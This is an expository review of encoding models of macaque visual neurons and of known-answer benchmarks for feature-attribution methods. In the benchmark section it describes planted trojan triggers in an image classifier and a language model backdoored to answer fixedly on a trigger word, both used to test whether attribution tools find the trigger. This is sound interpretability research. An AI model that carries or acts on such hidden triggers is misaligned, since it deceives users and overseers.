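# Encoding models of macaque visual cortex as known-answer tests for feature-attribution methods

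## Visual neurons, encoding models and attribution methods

An encoding model is a computer model that predicts how strongly a neuron fires when an animal looks at a given image. Encoding models of visual neurons, which neuroscientists also call digital twins, are usually artificial neural networks fitted to recordings from one to several hundred cells. Feature attribution methods, which come from machine learning, score how much each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, mattered to a network's output. Because an encoding model is itself a network, a method that runs on an image classifier also runs on a model of a monkey's neuron. For some of these neurons, experiments that involved no network have already given researchers a fair idea of what a correct explanation should contain. Such independent knowledge is scarce for most networks, which is largely why attribution methods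 are hard to check.

### Recording from macaque visual cortex

In the macaque, the pathway for recognising objects starts in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and passes through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Cells along this pathway signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. To measure a cell's response to an image, experimenters count its spikes in a short window after the image appears.

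*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4. The team recorded the V4 neurons themselves and took the V1 data from earlier work by the group behind *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (Cadena, Willeke and colleagues, 2024). Both sets of recordings used a thin silicon probe with 32 contacts along its length, inserted through the layers of the cortex. Each contact picks up several cells at once. Software detected spikes wherever the voltage exceeded five times the standard deviation of the noise, then grouped them by waveform shape. A person checked each group, partly by looking for a refractory period (a cell cannot fire again immediately after a spike, so a group with spikes too close together must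 mix two cells). During the recordings, the monkey earned juice for keeping its eyes on a small red dot while 15 images appeared in succession for 120 milliseconds each. Karantzas and colleagues counted spikes from 40 to 160 milliseconds after image onset in V1 and from 60 to 160 in V4, which lies further along the visual pathway. One day of recording yielded up to 20,000 pairs of image and spike count per neuron.

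Recordings from IT often come from Utah arrays, small grids of needle electrodes that stay in the cortex. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* describes the THINGS ventral stream dataset, which covers V1, V4 and IT with 15 such arrays in two monkeys and more than 20,000 photographs. An array site usually yields multi-unit activity, the pooled spikes of several neighbouring cells. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* describes well-isolated single neurons as the gold standard, but reports that arrays allowed about ten times as many images per site in the datasets it compares. This matters for attribution because a heatmap computed for a multi-unit site explains the summed activity of cells that may respond to different things.

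Every visual neuron has a receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its response. To map receptive fields, Cadena and colleagues showed a single black or white dot on a grey screen, moved it to a random place every 30 milliseconds, and averaged the images that came just before spikes. Together, the receptive fields of the cells along one probe covered about 2 degrees of visual angle in V1, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length, and about 8 degrees in V4. A stimulus in the region surrounding a receptive field can still raise or lower the response to a stimulus inside it, so the border is not sharp.

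A tuning curve plots a cell's response against one property of the stimulus while the experimenter holds the others fixed. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* describes the traditional procedure for orientation, which is to sweep a bar or a striped pattern (a grating) across the receptive field at a series of angles. *Analytic Model for Feature Maps in the Primary Visual Cortex* reproduces a cat cell's curve that peaks at 90 degrees. A typical orientation tuning curve is about 35 degrees wide at half its height. Experimenters can measure this tuning without a network, but doing so is harder further along the visual pathway. V4 cells respond to curved contours, textures and combinations of colour, and nobody can list in advance all the properties an experimenter would have to vary.

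### From an image to a predicted firing rate

Suppose an experimenter has shown images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and counted spikes $r_1,\dots,r_N$ from one neuron. The simplest model is a weighted sum of pixels. It fails even in V1, where complex cells respond to an edge at a given angle more or less wherever it falls inside the receptive field, which no weighting of pixels can express. Modellers therefore usually borrow a network, called the backbone, already trained on another task, typically classifying photographs. They run each image through the backbone and use the activations at an intermediate layer as features. These features form a stack of maps, one per channel (a type of feature), each with a value for every position in the image. The readout is the set of fitted weights that turns these features into the predicted response of one neuron.

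Ridge regression is a standard way to fit a readout. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the list of features of image $x$, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(r_j-w^\top\phi(x_j)\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

and the solution is $w=(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top r$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the feature lists of the $N$ images. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights. Without it the problem would often have no unique answer, because a backbone layer can easily hold more features than the experiment has images, and endless different weightings would then fit the recordings perfectly. The experimenter tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that predicts best on images set aside for the purpose. It is worth remembering, when a heatmap later comes out of such a model, that the penalty picked one weighting among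 many that would have predicted nearly as well.

Karantzas and colleagues used a similar recipe. Their V4 backbone is a robust version of ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, trained to keep its output stable under small worst-case changes to the image. Its weights stay fixed, and the features come from a block about halfway through. For V1, they used an early layer of ConvNeXt, a newer classifier. They fitted only the readout for 20 passes through the data, then trained the backbone's weights as well. The usual pattern is an early layer for V1 and a later one for V4. Cadena and colleagues compared 23 networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different visual task, and for most of them the best layer for V4 was deeper than the best layer for V1.

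The readout takes its features from a single position. For neuron $n$ the predicted response is

$$\hat r_n(x)=g\Bigl(\sum_k w_{n,k}\,\Phi_k(x)[\mu_n]+b_n\Bigr),$$

where $\mu_n$ is a position that the fitting procedure learns, $k$ runs over the channels, $b_n$ is a constant and $g$ is an increasing function that, in the V4 model, keeps the predicted rate positive. Cadena and colleagues had a specific reason for allowing only one position. A readout that combined several could do spatial computation of its own, for instance by assembling a complex cell out of simple edge detectors, and the backbone would get credit for it. The design is also cheap: each neuron needs only as many parameters as there are channels, plus four. In place of squared error the fit minimises the Poisson loss $\hat r-r\log\hat r$, which suits spike counts because their scatter grows with their mean. The V4 readout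 carries a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. For each area Karantzas and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

### Held-out correlation and the noise ceiling

A model this flexible can fit its training images and fail on all others, so it needs to be tested on held-out images. Karantzas and colleagues held out 75 photographs (150 for V4, where each appeared in colour and in grey), showed each one 20 to 50 times, and correlated the model's predictions with the neuron's average response. They then analysed only the neurons with a correlation above 0.4, which were 98% of the V1 cells and 52% of the V4 cells.

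A correlation of 0.4 or 0.7 means little until one knows what a perfect model would have scored. Show a neuron the same image twice and it will usually give two different spike counts. Write the count as a part $s$ that depends on the image, with variance $\sigma_s^2$ across images, plus noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. A perfect model predicts $s$ exactly, and its correlation with the average of $n$ repeats is

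$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}} .$$

This limit, the noise ceiling, equals the square root of the correlation between two repeats of the same images when responses are single trials ($n=1$). *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* therefore divides a model's correlation by this square root. The root is needed because both repeats contain noise, whereas only the trial does when it is compared with a noiseless model.

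Noise in the data can greatly lower a model's score. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) simulated an experiment with 362 stimuli and four repeats of each. Although the model was exactly right, its squared correlation with the simulated data averaged 0.67. They also found that some published corrections for noise make models look better than they are, so noise-corrected scores from different laboratories are not always comparable.

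Noise does not explain the weakness of many V4 models, though. In Cadena and colleagues' recordings, the image accounted for about 31% of the variance of single spike counts in V1 and 32% in V4. With 40 repeats, the formula gives a ceiling near 0.97 in both areas. The best of their 23 backbones reached 0.69 in V1, about half of the explainable variance, and 0.41 in V4, about an eighth. Robust backbones did better, but a V4 model of this kind still misses much of what the cell does, and an explanation of the model misses it too.

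### Formulas for attribution

Once fitted, a model neuron is a function $f(x)$ that always returns the same number for the same image and has a gradient that software can compute. Neuroscientists call experiments on such a model in silico, as opposed to in vivo. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues, 2025) used models of human brain scans to predict responses to 73,000 images for people who had each seen about 10,000. Karantzas and colleagues computed every model neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs.

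An attribution method takes one image and one model output and gives each pixel $x_i$ a number $R_i$. The numbers form a heatmap when arranged in the shape of the image. The arithmetic is the same whether the output is a classifier's score for "dog" or the predicted firing rate of a V4 cell. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the main methods into one notation.

Gradient saliency is the oldest of the gradient methods:

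$$R_i=\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

The absolute gradient measures how far the output would move if pixel $i$ changed slightly. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient is near zero even for a pixel that was decisive. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, object that the absolute value hides whether a pixel counted for or against the output. The sign matters for neurons because many cells in V1 and V4 are excited by some features and suppressed by others.

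Gradient times input, $R_i=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, keeps the sign and measures a different quantity from the gradient alone. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast of capital from two investments, $1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The gradient ranks the second investment higher because an extra unit there earns more. But with 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient times input ranks the first higher because it contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000.

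Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image:

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property known as completeness. The choice of baseline is awkward for a classifier, since a black image is also an image of something. For a visual neuron there is a natural candidate, the uniform grey screen that the monkey looks at before each trial and during which the experimenters record the cell's resting rate. (The model's own prediction for plain grey is an extrapolation, since its training images were photographs or rendered scenes.)

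Occlusion, which needs no gradient, covers a patch $p$ of the image with grey or some other filler and records the drop in the model's output, $R_p=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus p})$. The result depends on the size of the patch. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the heatmap concentrates on the main subject of the photograph only when the patches are large.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, extend the same idea to every possible combination of covered and uncovered parts. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, out of $d$ features in all, then

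$$R_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average change in the model's output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all orders of adding the features. Computing it exactly for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations. The V1 model's input has 93 by 93 pixels, so in practice researchers sample combinations of pixels or treat whole patches as the features.

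Attribution methods can disagree even on a simple function. A cell that fires only for a corner can be modelled as $f=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the contrasts of the corner's two arms, both equal to 1. Gradient saliency, gradient times input and occlusion with zero each give both arms a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the response. Integrated gradients from a blank baseline and Shapley values give each arm one half. If integrated gradients instead starts from an image that already contains the first arm, that arm scores 0 and the second scores 1. Sarpong and Commey use the same function to argue that none of these results is an error.

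Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced it as a way to get a coarse map of the regions that matter for a classifier's decision. With $A^k$ the $k$-th feature map of a late layer and $Z$ the number of positions in it,

$$L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Bigr),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}} ,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Something odd happens if one applies this at the layer from which a single-position readout takes its features. The gradient is zero everywhere except at $\mu_n$, so $\alpha_k$ is just the readout weight $w_{n,k}$ times a constant. Grad-CAM then multiplies these weights into the feature maps at all positions. The heatmap lights up wherever the cell's favoured combination of features occurs in the image, including positions that the readout never uses and whose features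 have exactly no effect on the prediction.

Guided backpropagation modifies the backward pass used to compute gradients. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit was active, and guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients at each ReLU. The resulting maps are sharp and tend to trace the edges in the image. Sarpong and Commey report that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, the maps looked much the same. This problem would be easy to miss in a model of V1, because V1 cells do respond to edges, so a map could look right while depending very little on the model.

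### Activation maximisation

Attribution starts from an image and explains one response to it. Activation maximisation starts from the neuron and searches for the image that drives it hardest:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=c}f_n(x).$$

The result is the neuron's most exciting image. Karantzas and colleagues began with random noise, computed the gradient of the predicted response with respect to the image, changed the image slightly in that direction and repeated this 256 times. The constraint on the norm $\lVert x\rVert$ fixes the overall contrast, so the search can't raise the response just by raising the contrast. For V4, they also fixed the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for natural photographs, so the search could change only the phases (roughly, where the light and dark parts fall). Minimizing the predicted response instead gives a least exciting image. The experimenter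 chooses these constraints, and they affect the resulting image, much as the choice of baseline affects integrated gradients.

### Nobody holds the correct map

Different attribution methods, applied to the same network and photograph, often highlight different regions as the most important. For a trained network, there is usually no way to check which heatmap is right, because the people who trained it know the correct label for each photograph but not which pixels the network used to classify it. *XAI-Units* (2025) traces this difficulty to the lack of ground-truth attributions, without which most evaluation metrics can only roughly rank the methods.

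Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods build in different definitions of importance. The corner cell supports their view. Heatmaps can still be tested, though. Once someone specifies the question, such as how much the response changes if this patch turns grey, anyone with the model can measure the answer. Some requirements also hold under any sensible definition of importance. One is that a part of the input that cannot change the output should score zero, and Grad-CAM on a single-position readout violates this requirement for whole regions of the feature map.

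Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with cells, whose wiring they could not read off either. They dealt with it by designing stimuli that differ in a known way. If two gratings differ only in angle, a difference in the average response must come from the angle. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who interpret artificial networks should borrow the tools of brain science in general. Designed stimuli could make up for the missing map, because researchers can use them to establish what drives a system and then check whether the attribution method finds it. A fact established this way, independently of the method under test, is a known answer. Encoding models suit this purpose unusually well, since researchers can show a model neuron any number of gratings, and may already have measured the corresponding cell's receptive field and tuning curve in the animal.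 However, Gifford and colleagues object to classic vision research as a whole that small sets of hand-picked stimuli risk reproducing the biases of whoever picked them, and this limits the approach here too. A cell that behaves like an orientation detector when it gets only gratings may do something more complicated with photographs.

An explanation of a model of a real neuron can be true of the model, the neuron, both or neither. The attribution literature calls an explanation faithful if it is true of the model, which can be checked without an animal by altering the image and running the model again. Checking whether it is true of the neuron requires recordings. If a V4 model reaches a correlation of 0.41, a heatmap may describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about the cell.

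Better prediction narrows the gap between model and neuron but does not close it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) holds the attribution method fixed (a Shapley estimator), varies the model, and finds that equally accurate models can give different attributions. Two encoding models could therefore have the same held-out correlation but produce conflicting heatmaps for the same cell and image. Each heatmap could be faithful to its own model, and the correlation would give no grounds for preferring either as an account of the cell. Karantzas and colleagues faced a version of this problem with their synthesised images, and tested them on independently trained models, which mostly also predicted extreme responses. They take this as confirmation that the images reflect genuine tuning. The agreement makes a quirk of one network an unlikely explanation, but the networks learned from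 the same spikes and could share an error. Detecting such an error would require showing the images to the monkey and recording the cell's responses.

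## Tests of interpretability tools on systems whose answer is known

Interpretability researchers have created test cases with known answers without any biology by planting a feature in the training images, cutting connections inside a network, or setting a network's weights by hand. A few others have done the reverse, testing neuroscientists' methods for studying brains on artificial systems, where an engineer can look up the right answer.

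### Answers planted in the training data

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into pictures of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared in every kind of scene, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Deleting the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91% to about 10%, which is chance, and raised the scene network's from 94% to 95.5%. Nobody knows exactly how much a dog's pixels matter to either network, but they must matter far more to the object network, and a sound attribution method should reflect that difference.

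The two researchers tested the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. They also tested TCAV, which scores a whole concept such as "dog" instead of individual pixels. TCAV and Grad-CAM separated the two networks best. In a finer version, a dog appeared in every image of one scene class, then of two classes, and so on up to all ten, which made it steadily less useful for telling scenes apart. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell as the dog appeared in more classes, while the maps from guided backpropagation kept its outline throughout.

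Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the network's outputs nearly unchanged. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient performed best on this test. Most of the other methods, including integrated gradients, scored the region much higher with the dog than without it in over 80% of images. The test may be a little harsh on these methods, because a patch can leave the output unchanged when some of its pixels raise the output and others lower it, and Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores.

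Earlier work had checked, by deletion, that its networks relied on the intended features, but several later benchmarks trained a network on designed images and assumed that it did. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that a network which tells squares from circles perfectly may use the whole square, its straight sides or just its corners. They trained a network on images whose designed features were objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that left out the central object would have been correct for this network, but a benchmark based on the design of the images would have counted it as an error. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when many models are equally accurate but use different information.

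Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted features that a network could hardly avoid using. They retrained a photograph classifier on data with a few deliberately mislabelled images, so that a chosen trigger would produce a chosen wrong answer, a planted fault that security researchers call a trojan. A smiley-face sticker on any image was the trigger for "bullfrog", and a fork was the trigger for "cicada". Of the 12 trojans, four used stickers, four used a texture spread over the whole image (such as jelly beans or wood grain) and four used everyday objects. The stickers worked at least 92% of the time, and the everyday objects worked between 31% and 43% of the time.

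For the stickers, the team ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images and correlated each heatmap with a mask of the sticker's position. Their baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it. The plain gradient, sampled Shapley values and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the image) did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did not beat it on average.

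A sticker that fills 8% of the image is easy for occlusion to find, but Casper and colleagues warn that the method struggles with very small features and with several features acting together. The mask is also only an approximate answer. The network learned the trojan through training, so it may respond to the smiley's eyes and ignore the yellow around them. A heatmap that highlighted only the eyes would then be correct but score lower against the mask.

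The same team tested tools that synthesise an image from scratch, including activation maximisation. A thousand people, in separate groups for each tool, saw the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With activation maximisation of the output unit for the wrong answer, people picked the trigger 12% of the time when the software built the image from spatial frequencies, and 37% of the time when a small auxiliary network generated it from the same classifier and unit. Anyone synthesising most exciting images for a neuron must also choose how to generate them, and these results suggest that the choice can determine whether a person recognises the feature.

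The best single tool, which adjusts an image generator to find a patch that fools the classifier, reached 47%, and none of the tools reliably recovered the textures. The team then opened the benchmark as a public competition. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) presents trojans as a basic sanity check, since real faults are unlikely to all resemble them.

### Answers built into the network

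Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, avoided the Rashomon effect by cutting the connections between parts of the input and certain outputs. In their DiFull test, they arranged four photographs in a grid, passed each separately through the convolutional layers of a trained classifier, and gave each its own set of outputs. The output for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three, so any score outside that photograph is an error, regardless of what the network uses within it. They also put the same class of object in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

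Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect on 2,000 grids, largely by construction, because the gradient through a cut connection is zero. Occlusion did well for a similar reason, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class because it averages the gradient over all positions, which removes the information about which copy mattered. It has the same defect with a single-position readout. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, did not have this problem. RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the image, often gave scores to disconnected photographs that happened to share a mask with the relevant one.

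On ordinary grids, with the connections intact, the methods ranked differently. When applied to the input pixels, most gradient methods spread their positive scores almost evenly over the four photographs, while Grad-CAM did well. But Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, which is easier. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient-times-input at the same late layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM.

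DiFull fixes where the scores must be zero and leaves open what they should be elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues settled this too, by setting every weight of their network by hand. The network names the colour that covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches. For a whole number $x$, the expression

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. It follows that $I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x))$ equals 1 only when $x=N$. Three such detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values of a colour, combine into

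$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\bigr),$$

which equals 1 only at a pixel of exactly that colour. Later layers count these pixels, and a final step turns the counts into competing probabilities. Every pixel of the target colour therefore counts equally in favour of the answer, and pixels of the rival colours count against it. With 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, the network is comparable in size to a small trained classifier.

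Zhang and colleagues scored each heatmap by its precision (the share of the total score that falls on relevant pixels) and its recall (how fully it covers them), and set a pass mark of 0.5 for the two combined. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background, a very dark grey (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a background pixel is certain to score zero only if the baseline matches it. For an encoding model, this favours using the grey screen as the baseline over black, a common default.

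DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign of their contributions wrong, which would be a serious fault in a study of visual neurons. LIME passed or failed depending on which software divided the image into regions. Grad-CAM passed, but Zhang and colleagues scored it only on positive contributions and against a blurred version of the answer, to allow for its coarse maps.

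In 2025, *XAI-Units* presented a collection of small hand-built networks, each designed around one behaviour that an attribution method might handle wrongly. In the "conflict" network, for example, one input cancels the effect of another. In the "switch" network, the weight of one input depends on the value of another, and in the "meaningful zero" network, an input matters precisely when its value is zero. The table gives the mean squared error of the attribution scores for five of these networks.

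| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Switch | Meaningful zero | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
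| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

DeepLIFT passes back differences from a baseline instead of gradients, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. All six methods are exact on a weighted sum, which is an easy case. Conflict is harder because the cancellation pushes the gradient inside the network to zero, so gradient-based methods give both inputs a score of zero. Something similar could happen in a model of a visual neuron when a suppressive feature silences the response to an exciting one. Gradient times input fails on a meaningful zero because it multiplies the gradient by that zero. If an encoding model codes mid-grey as zero, this method always gives mid-grey regions a score of zero.

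Some of the errors in the table probably come from differences in definition. The benchmark derives its correct scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. Shapley values split the credit for an interaction among the inputs involved, as they did for the corner cell, so on the switch network they may measure something slightly different from the benchmark's scores. Sarpong and Commey's objection therefore applies even to a network built by hand.

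A less debatable result was DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 on a network with deliberately irrelevant inputs. The researchers traced the error to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. When the step was put where DeepLIFT's inventors had it, the error was zero.

*XAI-Units* also includes a language model trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. On the version that responds most reliably, removing one word at a time put all of the attribution score on the trigger. Sampled Shapley values put 67% there, and integrated gradients put 4%. Integrated gradients may have done so badly because the straight line it follows from a baseline to a word passes through points that correspond to no word.

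### Methods that pass one test and fail another

Grad-CAM was among the best methods on pasted objects but failed on disconnected photographs. Integrated gradients was nearly perfect on the disconnected photographs but did poorly on trojans and conflicting inputs. These results do not support a general ranking, but they show which errors each method tends to make. Someone explaining a model neuron can check those errors against what the neuron is likely to do.

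Some tests evaluate a heatmap on the network it explains, without a planted answer. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in order of their scores and records how quickly the output rises. The deletion test removes pixels instead. Sensitivity-n removes groups of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their scores. Zhang and colleagues knew the correct map, so they could check all three tests against it.

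The tests were run on two versions of the colour-counting network, one as described and one with extra channels that made it behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The rank correlation between a test's ordering of the methods and the true ordering was lower for the second version, falling from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion, from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.81 to 0.65 for sensitivity-n.

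Covering part of an image with grey can change the response of an encoding model fitted to photographs. It is then unclear whether the response changed because the covered part mattered or because the model was not fitted to images with grey patches.

### Artificial systems in place of the brain

The known answers for real neurons come from neuroscience's own methods, so it matters how far those methods can be trusted. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three video games as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of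 the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happens to need, but an experimenter could wrongly conclude from the results that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

Some transistors also had strong tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none had a direct role in setting brightness. The curves were accurate measurements, but it would be a mistake to infer a function from them. A tuning curve can therefore serve as a known answer to whether a cell's response changes with, say, orientation, but it does not establish that the cell's function is to signal orientation.

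Jonas and Kording admit that a processor is very different from a brain. They argue that most of the differences should make the processor easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor and no noise, and an experimenter can reach every part of it.

*Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023), a University of Washington thesis, used systems much closer to the visual cortex. Fu mapped the receptive fields of units in three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18) with bars, as a physiologist would. Each unit was shown 33,984 black or white bars that varied in length, width, angle and position. To form a map, Fu summed the bars that produced at least half of the unit's maximum response to any bar, weighting each by the response it produced. Fu computed the reference map from the network's internals, using guided backpropagation on the 100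 natural image patches that drove the unit most strongly.

In AlexNet's second layer the two maps agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.81 between the horizontal positions of their centres. Agreement fell sharply in deeper layers. The best bar usually produced less than half of the average response to the ten best natural patches, and for some units no bar produced a positive response. Coloured bars produced stronger responses in some units, including one that responded to a magenta spot, but did not change the overall trend. VGG16 showed the same pattern as AlexNet, while the results for ResNet18 rose and fell from layer to layer.

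The drop in correlation probably overstates the problem. In AlexNet's deeper layers, almost all the reference maps are near the centre, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. However, the area of overlap between the maps, which does not have this weakness, also fell with depth in AlexNet and VGG16.

Using guided backpropagation as the "ground truth" is also awkward, because its maps barely changed in Yang and Kim's tests when the importance of the dog changed. Fu checked the AlexNet maps by occlusion, covering small patches with random noise and recording the change in response, and found almost perfect agreement. That makes the reference maps credible as outlines of where a unit is sensitive, which is enough for the thesis. If the result carries over to cortex, a receptive field mapped with bars or dots is a safer known answer in V1 than in V4.

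Researchers who compare backbones by how well they predict recordings often treat the best predictor as the best account of how the brain area works. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this inference by replacing the recordings with the activations of a known network and checking whether the candidate with the right architecture predicted them best. The candidates were six networks of different designs, including one with the same architecture as the target but trained from a different random start. The conditions were favorable, with no noise and "recordings" from 3,000 units per layer.

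With ridge regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a different one scored highest for several layers in three of the targets. For instance, ResNet18, an ordinary feedforward network, came out as most similar to CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a monkey might have concluded that the recorded area depends on feedback.

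Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment, which compares two whole populations of units at once. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the responses of the two populations, with one row per image and each column centred on zero, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This measure picked the right network for every target, though sometimes by a small margin. Natural photographs separated the candidates better than textures and noise did, even for early layers.

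The broader question of whether a target uses convolution or attention (the mechanism behind transformers) was harder to answer. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, excluding the target's exact architecture. For many layers, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. They also report that AlexNet predicts recordings from macaque cortex about as well as it predicts another AlexNet, so higher scores of this kind may do little to distinguish architectures.

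Mistaking one architecture for another is less of a problem for a heatmap than for a theory of the circuit. Which pixels matter depends only on how the output varies with the input, and that can be the same in two networks with different internals. An explanation that refers to the model's inner steps, such as a feedback loop or a particular intermediate feature, can be wrong even when that relationship is the same.

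### What a good test needs

The known answer has to be independent of the kind of method being tested. Fu's reference maps, for example, would be useless for judging guided backpropagation, and any benchmark that defines importance by removing inputs favors occlusion. Receptive fields and tuning curves measured in an animal meet this condition.

The system also has to be complicated in the ways that real systems are. Hand-set weights give an exact answer but make the system somewhat less realistic, which affected the results in *XAI-Units*. On conflicting inputs, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 with the hand-built network and 0.060 with a network trained on the same task, perhaps because training spreads the conflict over many units. Encoding models are more realistic because their backbones are often the same classifiers that people want to explain.

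Finally, a failure in the test should predict failure in use. Yang and Kim argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. The integrated-gradients result is a counterexample, because the artificial case was the harder one. Casper and colleagues doubt that failing their own benchmark is strong evidence against a tool, even though they suspect trojans are easier to find than ordinary faults. The DeepLIFT error carries over to actual use most clearly, because anyone who used that version of the library in the same way ran the same faulty code.

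Passing a known-answer test is weaker evidence than failing one. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a bad score on one network shows that a method is not faithful across a whole class of networks, but a good score on one network doesn't show that the method is faithful on the others. This favours testing on systems that resemble the one to be explained. For visual neurons, the simplest such system is a model neuron defined by a formula. Its answer is known exactly, but it leaves out anything the real cell does that the formula doesn't describe.

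## Attribution scores for one model neuron with a known formula

Take, purely as an illustration, a neuron whose response depends on only two numbers. The first, $c$, is how strongly the image drives the centre of the receptive field. The second, $s$, is how strongly the image drives a surrounding region that suppresses the cell. The response, as a fraction of the highest possible firing rate, is

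$$r=\frac{c^2}{1+c^2+s^2}.$$

With $c=2$ and $s=1$ this gives 4/6, or 0.667. This cell's function is fully known, so if knowing a function were enough to determine one correct attribution, it should be enough here.

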